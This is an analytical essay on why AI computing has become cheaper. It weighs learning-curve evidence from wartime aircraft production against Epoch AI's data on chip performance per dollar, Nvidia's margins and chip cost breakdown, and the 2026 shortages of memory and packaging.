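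Their method can't show whether workers became quicker with experience or companies spent more on machines and research for products they made in large numbers. Economists long attributed the falling cost of Liberty ships, the war's mass-produced cargo vessels, to learning by shipyard workers. Using better data on equipment, Thompson found in 2001 that most of the improvement came from investment in machinery and buildings.

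### What aircraft plants did when they ran out of capacity

Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, doubts that the government ignored costs entirely. Officials wanted aircraft quickly and gave orders to the plants most likely to deliver them. The production lines that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 were already more productive than other lines 16 months earlier, so part of the traditional learning curve reflects efficient plants getting more orders.

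Ilzetzki gets around this by using the fact that military strategy determined how many bombers, fighters or transport planes the country needed. If other plants are suddenly building more bombers, any one bomber plant has probably also received more orders, for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. He uses only the part of the change in each plant's output that comes from this demand, and compares production lines with each other over time.

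On average, 1% more demand raised the number of aircraft built per hour of labor by about a third of a percent within a year. If this relationship held for large changes, doubling demand would reduce the labor needed for each aircraft by about a fifth. The gain was similar after Ilzetzki accounted for floor space and the number of shifts each plant ran, so it didn't come only from using the buildings for longer.

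Labor productivity rose 60% more in response to demand at plants that were already running close to their limits than at plants with more spare capacity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", because a full plant has no idle machines to use and must find a better way of working. Aircraft makers replaced custom building with assembly lines and standard parts, sent work to subcontractors, and tried to reduce absenteeism.

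These results show that demand can lower cost, but they don't confirm Wright's law in its usual form. Ilzetzki found that the effect of accumulated experience faded quickly once he accounted for current production, but Lafond and colleagues found that current production hardly mattered once they accounted for experience. Experience and current production usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate, and Ilzetzki warns against reading his result as a rejection of learning. Plants may also have forgotten much of what they learned within months.

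### From bombers to chips

Wartime factories mostly made the same design for years. Boeing froze the design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of the eventual 6,981. A chipmaker moves to a new node every few years, and much of what its engineers know about avoiding defects may not apply to the new one. Lafond and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to products with a succession of designs. The closest comparison in the chip industry is therefore a single node or memory generation. For that, Irwin and Klenow's figure of 20% matches Wright's for airplanes.

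Aircraft makers also had easier improvements available. They were switching from craft work to mass production, which an industry can do only once. Even in late 1942, the typical plant used just over half of its potential working hours. A modern fab already mass-produces its chips, and a full one has no unused hours to fill. Engineers can still look for ways to get more wafers out of the same machines, as TSMC has done at 3nm, but they probably have less left to gain than aircraft makers did.

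The wartime effect could be smaller than the effect in the chip industry because the government reimbursed most aircraft makers for their costs and limited their profits, so they kept little of any saving. A chipmaker that improves its yield can keep the whole saving until competition or a customer forces it to lower its price.

If the 20% learning rate applies to wafers, practice can make a new node much cheaper. Raising cumulative output from 10,000 wafers to one million would cut the cost by 77%. But if learning starts over with each node, as it mostly did in DRAM, costs are high again at the start of the next one, and practice contributes little to the decline in costs over several decades. Even if all the experience carried over, 10% annual growth in cumulative wafer output would lower costs by only about 3% a year, and 20% growth by about 6%.

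Those figures leave out any density improvements that the extra sales help pay for. The wartime studies can't measure that effect either, because successful military research could show up as experience with a product, as part of the general time trend, or as a better weapon that cost no less to make.

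## Why has an operation on an AI chip become cheaper?

Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more computing performance each year between 2023 and 2025 (90% interval 36–66%). This means the cost of a given amount of performance fell by about 33% a year. Transistors were getting cheaper by perhaps 5% a year after 28nm, and manufacturing experience probably adds only a few percent more, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

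### New chips, not cheaper old ones

For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid for them:

> performance per dollar = sum of (performance × number sold) ÷ sum of (price × number sold)

The estimate covers 24 chips, with prices in 2025 dollars. The table gives the average for five of the twelve quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's spending data and scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. The GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia's B200 and B300 Blackwell chips sold in systems with Nvidia's own CPU.

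| Quarter | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100. It then roughly doubled within a year as they switched to Blackwell.

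Individual chips hardly got cheaper in this estimate. The H100's performance per dollar rose by 25% over the three years, partly because Epoch AI cut its assumed price from $30,000 to $26,000 and partly because of inflation. Every other chip has a single price throughout. The estimate would miss most discounts that came with growing sales, so it can't be used to test whether a given chip gets cheaper as its maker sells more of it.

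A longer comparison, over nine years, gives the same improvement of 49% a year. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective.

### What counts as an operation?

Epoch AI measures a chip's performance as its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, rather than in plain FLOP. It does this because chips usually run about twice as fast when each number has half as many bits. A chip that can do 1,000 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 2,000 on 4-bit numbers, scores 8,000 either way.

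The gains look much larger without this weighting. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang, compares each chip at the shortest number format it supports. By this measure, performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the B200. Weighting by bits divides that gain by four. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, meaning that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. Excluding sparsity halves the remaining gain, to about 130-fold.

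The alternative is to count plain FLOP but keep the number format fixed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* for GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, and found that performance per dollar grew by 41% a year for 16-bit numbers and 31% for 32-bit numbers, before adjusting for inflation. Without adjusting for inflation, Epoch AI's 49% becomes 45%. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a unit of computing speed fell by about 24% a year across a wider range of GPUs. This is equivalent to performance per dollar growing by 32% a year, almost the same as the 32-bit result.

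Bit weighting makes number formats comparable only if halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. On the B300, halving the length from 8 bits to 4 more than triples the speed, from 4,500 trillion to 14,000 trillion operations per second, so the chip's weighted score is 56% higher at 4 bits. Epoch AI's 200-fold gain over the P100 matches the 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the gain would be about 130-fold, and the gain per dollar would be 24-fold instead of 37-fold.

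This affects the recent trend because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. If the GB300 were counted at its 8-bit speed, Epoch AI's data would show growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. A buyer who needs 8-bit arithmetic would get slightly less of it per dollar from a GB300 than from a GB200, although the GB300 has more memory.

All these figures use peak speeds. A chip often spends time waiting for data, so the cost of useful work can fall faster or more slowly than the cost of an operation at peak speed.

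### Nvidia's own breakdown

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has published two breakdowns of how the company's chips became faster. His talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) explains a 1,000-fold gain between the K20X of 2012 and the H100. Nvidia's account of that talk, *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt), stresses that the move from 28nm to 5nm contributed only a factor of 2.5. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, where the gain reaches about 5,000-fold.

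The factors in each column of the table multiply to give its total. The last column adjusts the 2024 breakdown to count operations roughly as Epoch AI does, weighted by bits and without sparsity.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | K20X to B200, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
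| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | – |
| Larger die area | – | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,800 | 300 |

A 4,800-fold gain is about twelve doublings, and the manufacturing process provided fewer than two of them. The adjusted gain is about eight doublings, with the same contribution from the manufacturing process.

Circuits for shorter numbers need much less silicon. In one 45nm design that Dally cites, the circuits for multiplying and adding 32-bit numbers take up about 11,900 square micrometres, while those for 16-bit numbers take up 3,000. A designer can therefore fit four times as many 16-bit circuits in the same area without making the transistors any smaller. The numbers became eight times shorter, from 32 bits to 4, but speed rose 32-fold, and this saving in area explains the factor of four left in the last column.

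A GPU uses less energy per operation when each instruction does more arithmetic. To carry out an instruction, the GPU has to fetch it, decode it and collect the data, which takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in Dally's example. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy is overhead. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 picojoules for overhead, so overhead falls to about a fifth of the total. Nvidia introduced circuits for such instructions, called tensor cores, in 2017. The first version did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle.

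Higher density probably contributed more than the small factor for the manufacturing process suggests. In TechPowerUp's figures, density rises 3.3-fold between 10nm and 5nm alone, so a factor of 2.5 for the whole move from 28nm to 5nm must measure something else. It probably reflects how much less energy the same circuit needs on a newer node, since power now limits what a chip can do. Tensor cores and additional arithmetic circuits also take transistors, so Dally's other factors probably include some of the benefit of higher density.

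In an older model, density accounts for much more of the progress. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all progress. Its forecasts are for 32-bit arithmetic, so they exclude gains from shorter formats. The model predicted that 32-bit performance would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Dally's slides already list the H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with tensor cores and a shortened version of the 32-bit format.

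Whether tensor cores are counted also explains much of a disagreement about how fast 16-bit performance per chip has grown. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds growth of 36% a year, which he attributes mainly to higher transistor counts, better manufacturing and specialised design, and treats tensor cores as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues include tensor cores and find 62%. The ratio between the two estimates grows by about 19% a year, partly because Rahman's data cover more kinds of chips.

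Designers also made room for AI arithmetic by removing other circuits. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but AI doesn't. The B300 has so few 64-bit circuits that AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia can't repeat this trade, because the B300 has little 64-bit hardware left to remove.

Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, continues the pattern. It has 336 billion transistors, compared with Blackwell's 208 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026*. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives its speed as 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 10,000 trillion for the first Blackwell chips. Speed rose fivefold with only 1.6 times as many transistors. Rubin is 3.6 times as fast as the B300, a smaller gain because the B300 already favoured 4-bit arithmetic.

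### Why Blackwell was better value

Density contributed little to the gains of 2023–2025, as the switch from the H100 to the GB200 shows. Nvidia made the H100 at 5nm and the GB200's B200 chips at 4nm, which Epoch AI notes is in the same process family. Dally's factor for the manufacturing process rises by only a fifth between the two chips. The main change is that the B200 joins two of the largest dies a lithography machine can print, so that they work as one chip. Twice the silicon and a process factor a fifth higher give 2.4 times the speed, close to the 2.5-fold increase Nvidia advertises for 8-bit arithmetic.

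Doubling the silicon improves performance per dollar only if price rises by a smaller factor than speed. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 sells for around $37,000, about 1.4 times the 2025 price of an H100. Buyers therefore get 2.5 times the speed for 1.4 times the price, or about 75% more performance per dollar.

The B200 has twice as many logic dies as the H100 and 2.4 times as much memory, so it probably costs more than twice as much to produce. Production cost rose by more than the price, so Nvidia's percentage margin on the chip itself must have been lower than on the H100. A large part of the improvement for buyers in 2025 came from Nvidia's pricing rather than from a fall in production cost per operation.

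### The parts of a $6,400 chip

The logic dies do all of the B200's arithmetic but account for only a seventh of its production cost. The table shows how Epoch AI estimated each part's cost.

| Part | Cost | Share | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% | 192 GB at about $15 per GB |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue, divided by chips shipped |
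| Failed packages | $1,000 | 16% | 65–95% of packages work |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% | $17,000 per wafer; about 60% of dies work |
| Other parts and assembly | about $500 | 8% | Circuit board, power delivery, testing |

Failed packages are expensive because Nvidia can't recover the dies and memory inside them. If a fifth of packages fail, die and memory costs per good chip rise by 25%, or about $950. Epoch AI gives a range of $420 to $1,700 for this added cost, which is the most uncertain item in the estimate.

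Cheaper transistors would make a chip like the B200 only slightly cheaper. If the cost per transistor halved, the B200 would cost about $560 less to make, including the savings on dies lost in failed packages. That is 9% of the production cost and less than 2% of a $35,000 price.

Denser transistors can still make each operation much cheaper, even if the transistors themselves are no cheaper. Suppose a new node fits twice as many transistors into the same two dies, but each wafer costs twice as much. The cost per transistor stays the same, and the chip's production cost rises by 18%, to about $7,500. If the chip also does twice as much arithmetic, the production cost of each operation falls by 41%, because the same memory and packaging now serve twice as many operations.

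Most of that saving disappears if the memory has to grow too. With twice the memory, the chip would cost about $11,100 to make, and the cost per operation would fall by only 13%. The move from the H100 to the B200 was closer to this second case, since memory grew almost as much as speed.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, while the share for logic dies stayed at 13–14%. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. These shares are uncertain. If every cost estimate were wrong in the direction least favourable to the trend, memory's share could have fallen from 62% to 54%.

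New chips carry more memory, and a shortage has affected its price, but memory was improving slowly per dollar long before the shortage. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that since 2007, the amount of memory a GPU buyer gets per dollar has grown by 9% a year, and the speed at which the memory delivers data by about 8%, compared with 41% for 16-bit arithmetic. The cost of a task that has to wait for data from memory has therefore fallen by only about 7% a year.

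### What the margin pays for

At Nvidia's gross margin of about 80%, a chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for $32,000. At a 50% margin, it would sell for $12,800, and a dollar would buy 2.5 times as much performance. Performance per dollar rose by the same factor in Epoch AI's data between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025.

Nvidia's overall margin is below 80% because it sells most Blackwell chips in servers and racks, whose other parts probably have lower margins. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Out of that margin it pays its operating expenses, which are research, chip design, software, sales and administration. The table breaks down each $100 of revenue.

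| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production and other direct costs | $26.60 | $25.20 |
| Operating expenses | $10.20 | $7.90 |
| Operating profit | $63.20 | $66.90 |

Nvidia's revenue doubled over the year, while its operating expenses rose by 57%, so it was spreading its fixed costs over more sales, as the volume explanation predicts. But the saving came to only $2.30 per $100 of revenue, and Nvidia kept it as profit. If it had passed the whole saving on to customers, prices would have been about 2% lower.

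At the volumes it sold in the latest quarter, Nvidia could have charged about two-thirds less and still broken even, including its fixed costs. Some of the $6,400 is profit for TSMC and the memory makers, so the cost of making the chip across the whole supply chain is lower than that.

*Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% in the following quarter. A lower margin can result from higher production costs as well as lower prices, so it doesn't necessarily mean better value for buyers.

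A percentage margin also magnifies the effect of memory costs on a chip's price. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300's additional memory, roughly 100 GB, costs Nvidia about $1,500. If Nvidia earns a 75% margin on that memory, the chip's price rises by $6,000. Nvidia doesn't publish prices for individual chips, so Epoch AI used this reasoning and analysts' reports to estimate that the GB300 sells for $38,000 to $49,000.

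### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper

In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times as much, and the GB300 2.3 times as much.

These figures are based on different kinds of prices. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses what customers pay, including Nvidia's margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. For example, Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom at production cost plus Broadcom's margin. That price excludes what Google spends on designing the TPU and the markup it adds when it rents the chip to customers.

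If a B200 were priced at its production cost of $6,400, it would overtake the TPU v6e in performance per dollar, delivering about nine times as much as an H100 at its 2025 price. This comparison slightly favors Nvidia, because the TPU's price still includes Broadcom's margin. But it suggests that Google's advantage comes mostly from not paying Nvidia's margin, rather than from a chip that is cheaper to make.

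Google still saves money by using its own chips. It claims that its newer Ironwood TPU costs about 44% less to own and run than a GB200 server, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). But Google has to pay for the design, so it needs to use or sell enough TPUs for the saving to exceed that cost. At $725 million, the published estimate for a large 2nm chip, the design would add $725 to the cost of each TPU if Google made a million of them, and $7,250 if it made only 100,000.

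In-house chips don't explain much of the 49% trend. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 together made up 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving them out lowers that quarter's performance per dollar by about 6%. In-house chips could matter more as Google sells TPUs to other companies, but Epoch AI points out that those sales will change the comparison, because outside customers will pay Google's margin.

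### Better designs and the sales that pay for them

Much of the gain since 2012 came from better chip designs. Shorter number formats and tensor cores get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Denser chips have more room for these features, but the features are not a result of density, and making more chips does not automatically produce them.

Sales volume can explain these improvements indirectly, because sales have to cover the fixed cost of chip design. Dally leads a research team of more than 300 people, and a company with few customers could not afford both that team and a new flagship chip every year or two. Large sales to AI developers also made it worthwhile for Nvidia to give up 64-bit performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider AI's demand for computing the main driver of progress in GPUs.

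But the recent AI boom didn't pay for the most important ideas. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, years before its AI revenue took off in 2023. Its graphics and scientific computing business could already pay for chip research. The boom may have sped up later improvements, but nobody has shown by how much.

Some of these gains can't happen again. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink number formats below the 4 to 8 bits that AI now uses. But Dally expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from better number formats, more sparsity and less movement of data, though he has an interest in Nvidia's chips continuing to improve. Without such gains, chips would have to improve mainly through better manufacturing and larger packages. In Dally's breakdown, the manufacturing process contributed a factor of three over twelve years, or about 10% a year.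 Larger packages add speed but need more silicon and memory, so they make each operation much cheaper only if sellers accept a lower margin.

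## Does a surge in demand raise or lower the price of compute?

A surge in demand can raise the price of compute until manufacturers have had time to expand, even if production costs are falling. In 2026, during the AI boom, the contract price of DRAM nearly tripled in nine months, and TSMC was raising its wafer prices. These increases are consistent with the explanation that higher sales volume makes chips cheaper, because that explanation is about what chips cost to make after manufacturers have had time to expand.

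### Before and after new fabs open

In the short run, the number of fabs is fixed. A manufacturer whose fabs are full can't sell many more chips, so when buyers want more, the price rises until enough of them give up. Suppose that each 1% rise in price reduces the amount buyers want by about ε%. Then:

> new price ÷ old price = (growth in demand ÷ growth in supply)^(1/ε)

Demand growth here means the amount buyers would purchase at the old price, as a multiple of what they purchased before. If demand grows by 50% and supply stays the same, the ratio in brackets is 1.5. With an ε of 1.8, a typical estimate for memory chips, the price rises by 25%. With an ε of 0.4, the price rises to 2.8 times its old level.

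The lower value is probably more accurate in the first months of a shortage. A company that has spent billions of dollars on AI chips won't leave them idle when the other memory in its servers doubles in price.

In the long run, high prices lead manufacturers to build more fabs. They keep building as long as they expect the price to cover their average cost, including the fab itself, and the extra output pushes the price back towards that cost. If the volume explanation is right, the new average cost will be lower than the old one. But it could be higher, because new fabs need more expensive equipment and TSMC's overseas sites cost more to run.

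### What AI chips used in 2025

Different parts of an AI chip ran short at different times. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies (3nm to 5nm). It estimated the four companies' use from their chip sales, die sizes and yields. For the supply of logic dies, it divided TSMC's revenue from these nodes by assumed wafer prices, then added other foundries' share. The exact percentages depend on many such assumptions, but the gap between 12% and 90% is too large to be the result of errors in them.

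Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. AI companies' large share of each doesn't prove this on its own, because manufacturers build CoWoS packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory mostly for AI chips. AI companies would have used most of both even if there had been plenty. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave better evidence in July 2026, when he told analysts that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

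TSMC's 5nm and 3nm lines were full in the third quarter of 2025, so the 12% does not mean that it had spare logic wafers. AI companies could get more wafers quickly only if makers of phones, PCs and other products got fewer.

The four AI chip designers had a lot of room to take wafers from other buyers. In 2025 they used about 400,000 of the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers supplied, and everyone else used about 2.9 million. If the four had doubled their use without any new fabs, the others would have lost only 14% of their wafers. If AI's use doubled every year, it would take about three years to reach the whole 2025 supply.

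Sales of phones and other products also covered most of the fixed cost of these fabs. If that cost is divided equally among wafers, AI chips account for about 12% of it. AI companies could therefore use a leading-edge process that other customers had largely paid for, and didn't have to wait for a fab of their own.

Growth of this kind doesn't lower the cost of a wafer, though, because the fab processes no more wafers than before. It spreads only the AI chip designers' own fixed costs over more chips.

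AI companies couldn't take packaging capacity from others in the same way, because they already used nearly all of it, so TSMC had to build more. CoWoS capacity grew roughly fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI's figures. Even that didn't end the shortage, as Wei's remark shows.

HBM is somewhere in between. AI companies bought nearly all of it, but HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies, so memory makers can produce more by making less ordinary memory for phones and PCs. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), based on research by the firm TrendForce, describes a broader shift, in which memory makers keep moving capacity to server memory because AI demand is strong and profits are high. Phone makers still can't get enough memory, even though they are making fewer phones.

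By late 2026, AI had less room to grow by taking manufacturing capacity from other products. High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter and smartphones 21%, according to 张's transcript. These shares can't be compared directly with the 12%, because they measure revenue rather than wafers, and high-performance computing includes ordinary processors as well as AI chips. But TSMC is now building more 3nm fabs, which it would have little need to do if AI companies could keep taking capacity from phones.

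### How long it takes to expand

A company can get a small amount of computing almost immediately by renting existing chips. Larger amounts require new equipment, then new buildings, then new fabs. Epoch AI estimates the lead time for each, measured from when investors commit to the project.

| What has to happen | Size of the investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
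| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The second column shows what AI developers spend on computing, not the price of the fab or building. On these estimates, lead times grow by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in computing, though Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be half that.

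A company in a hurry can shorten some of these times a lot. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. Fabs are harder to speed up because they depend on other companies' factories. ASML's machines take 12–18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and raise yields. ASML also has to expand. In July TSMC expected no bottlenecks in its plans, but in October it described the supply of equipment as tight.

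TSMC's schedule is faster than Epoch AI's estimate for a new fab. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional 3nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years later. It already has a site there and a working process, and it may have started preparing before the announcement. Another 3nm fab in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC also plans to more than double its 2nm capacity in 2027.

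So most of the wafers that customers wanted in 2026 beyond what existing lines could make will have to come from fabs that open in 2027 or later. Until then, TSMC can convert old machines and get more wafers out of lines already running at capacity, much as the wartime aircraft plants Ilzetzki studied did.

### Memory prices in late 2026

The short-run effect is clearest in DRAM. The table combines estimates for 2026 from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) with a TrendForce forecast in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The last column multiplies the changes together.

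| Quarter | Change on the previous quarter | Price (first quarter of 2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | about +80% | 180 |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% | 252 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | 277–290 |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | 291–319 |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | 300–344 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 300–361 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 300–380 |

东方财富网 puts the fourth-quarter rise at about 20%, which would bring the price to just over three times its level at the start of the year.

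If ε were 1.8, demand would have had to grow more than six times as fast as supply to raise the price this much, but if ε were 0.4, it would only have had to outgrow supply by about 50%. The lower value is much easier to believe, so a fairly ordinary gap between demand and supply may explain a very large price rise.

TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. At the prices in the table, DRAM would cost 47–71% more on average in 2027 than in 2026, so the amount of DRAM sold would grow by at most about 15%, and perhaps not at all. This calculation is rough because the revenue includes HBM, while the prices are for ordinary DRAM. But it suggests that most of the extra revenue in 2027 will come from higher prices rather than from selling more memory.

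Some buyers will get less than before. Industry sources quoted by Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to fall by 30–50% for two to three quarters. They probably mean the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, since TrendForce expects total output to grow. Some of those contracts also keep prices within an agreed range, which makes the shortage look milder for large buyers.

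HBM is getting more expensive too. TrendForce puts HBM4, the newest generation, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Epoch AI assumed about $15 per gigabyte for the older HBM in a B200. At the new prices, the B200's 192 GB would cost $4,600 to $8,400 instead of $2,900. HBM4 is also faster, so not all of the difference is due to the shortage.

The price of memory can nearly triple without any change in what it costs to make. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. At that margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs $14 to make. If the same chip had cost $14 to make before the shortage and sold for $36, the margin would have been 61%.

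### Wafers and TSMC's spending

Wafer prices have risen far less than memory prices. Reported increases for 3nm wafers in 2026 and for 2027 are 15–20%. Wei told analysts that TSMC wouldn't suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive that. Instead, TSMC decides with its customers how to divide the available wafers, so a shortage can be severe even when prices rise little.

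TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has still grown. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 59.5% on revenue of $33.1 billion, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. A year later it was 66.4% on $46.7 billion. Revenue rose by 41% over that year, while production costs rose by about 17%.

If TSMC had held its margin at 59.5%, its prices in the later quarter could have been 17% lower. The rise in margin fits the volume explanation if fuller fabs lowered the cost of each wafer and TSMC kept the saving. It also fits a shortage in which TSMC raised prices and its costs didn't fall.

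TSMC is spending much of the extra money on capacity. It plans $60–64 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from roughly $41 billion in 2025. Between 70% and 80% of the 2026 budget is for advanced processes, and 10–20% is for packaging, testing, masks and other items. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect, on average, capital spending of $75 billion in 2027.

In October 2026, TSMC raised its forecast for that year's sales growth to 44% without changing its capital spending budget (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Spending more then wouldn't have produced any more wafers in 2026.

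### What the buyers pay

Cloud companies increased their spending much faster than TSMC did. TrendForce estimated in August that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage account for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

These figures imply that for every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, with $93 going to memory and storage and $105 to everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. In 2027 they would spend $297, with $202 going to memory and storage and $95 to everything else. Spending on everything else would therefore fall by 9% in 2027, which would be strange during a boom.

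That is possible if a memory shortage holds up orders for everything else, but Microsoft's accounts suggest that TrendForce's shares are too high. Microsoft told investors in April 2026 that about two-thirds of its capital spending that quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs. If memory and storage took 68% of total capital spending, the short-lived equipment share would have nothing left for processors.

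Microsoft estimated a smaller effect from higher prices. In April it expected to invest about $190 billion in calendar 2026, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. The same equipment would have cost about $165 billion without the increases, so each dollar bought about 13% less. Microsoft made this estimate before most of the year's rise in DRAM prices, so the final effect may be larger.

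By October Microsoft's forecast for the year had dropped to about $170 billion, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*. An accounting change for leased data centers had already reduced the figure to about $175 billion, as CFO Dive reports, and some capacity from outside suppliers arrived late. The drop therefore isn't evidence that components had become cheaper, and Microsoft still named higher memory and storage costs as one reason it would spend more in the first half of 2027.

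### What it costs to rent a chip

Companies that rent chips also faced high prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October on an index of transactions, and gives a median advertised price of $3.53. In late November a B200 cost $9.52 an hour and a B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 and B300 figures are "implied" prices and may not match what customers paid.

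A B200 rented around the clock at $9.52 an hour brings in its estimated purchase price of $37,000 in a little over five months. The owner also pays for the server, network, building and electricity, but the rent still looks high for a chip that lasts several years.

The newer B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, but it cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much to rent. Renters doing 8-bit work paid roughly 8–40% more per operation on the B200, unless the job also benefited from its larger memory. Buyers, however, got about 75% more performance per dollar when they moved from the H100 to Blackwell, the B200's generation. If the rental figures are right, chip owners kept that gain during the shortage.

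### A refutation or a delay?

Someone who doubts the volume explanation can point out that AI chip sales had been growing quickly since 2023. TSMC increased packaging capacity fivefold in two years, yet packaging was still short in 2026. Buyers got 49% more performance per dollar each year between 2023 and 2025, but mainly because of new designs and Nvidia's pricing, not cheaper manufacturing. If Bajarin's model is right, each transistor also costs more to make at the newest nodes, and opening more fabs won't change that by itself.

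A delay in adding capacity explains the rise in memory prices better than higher production costs do. Higher costs would have reduced manufacturers' margins or at best left them unchanged, but margins rose along with prices. High margins give manufacturers a reason to expand, and the effect on prices should become visible as new capacity opens.

Supply can lag demand for a long time if manufacturers choose not to expand. Three companies make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and each earns more per chip while memory is scarce. TSMC is cautious about expanding because an empty fab is expensive. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

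Prices will probably fall once enough capacity opens, but that won't be evidence that higher volume lowers production costs, because prices fall when a shortage ends whether or not it does. The useful comparison is between the new price and the price buyers would have paid if the old trend had continued without a boom.

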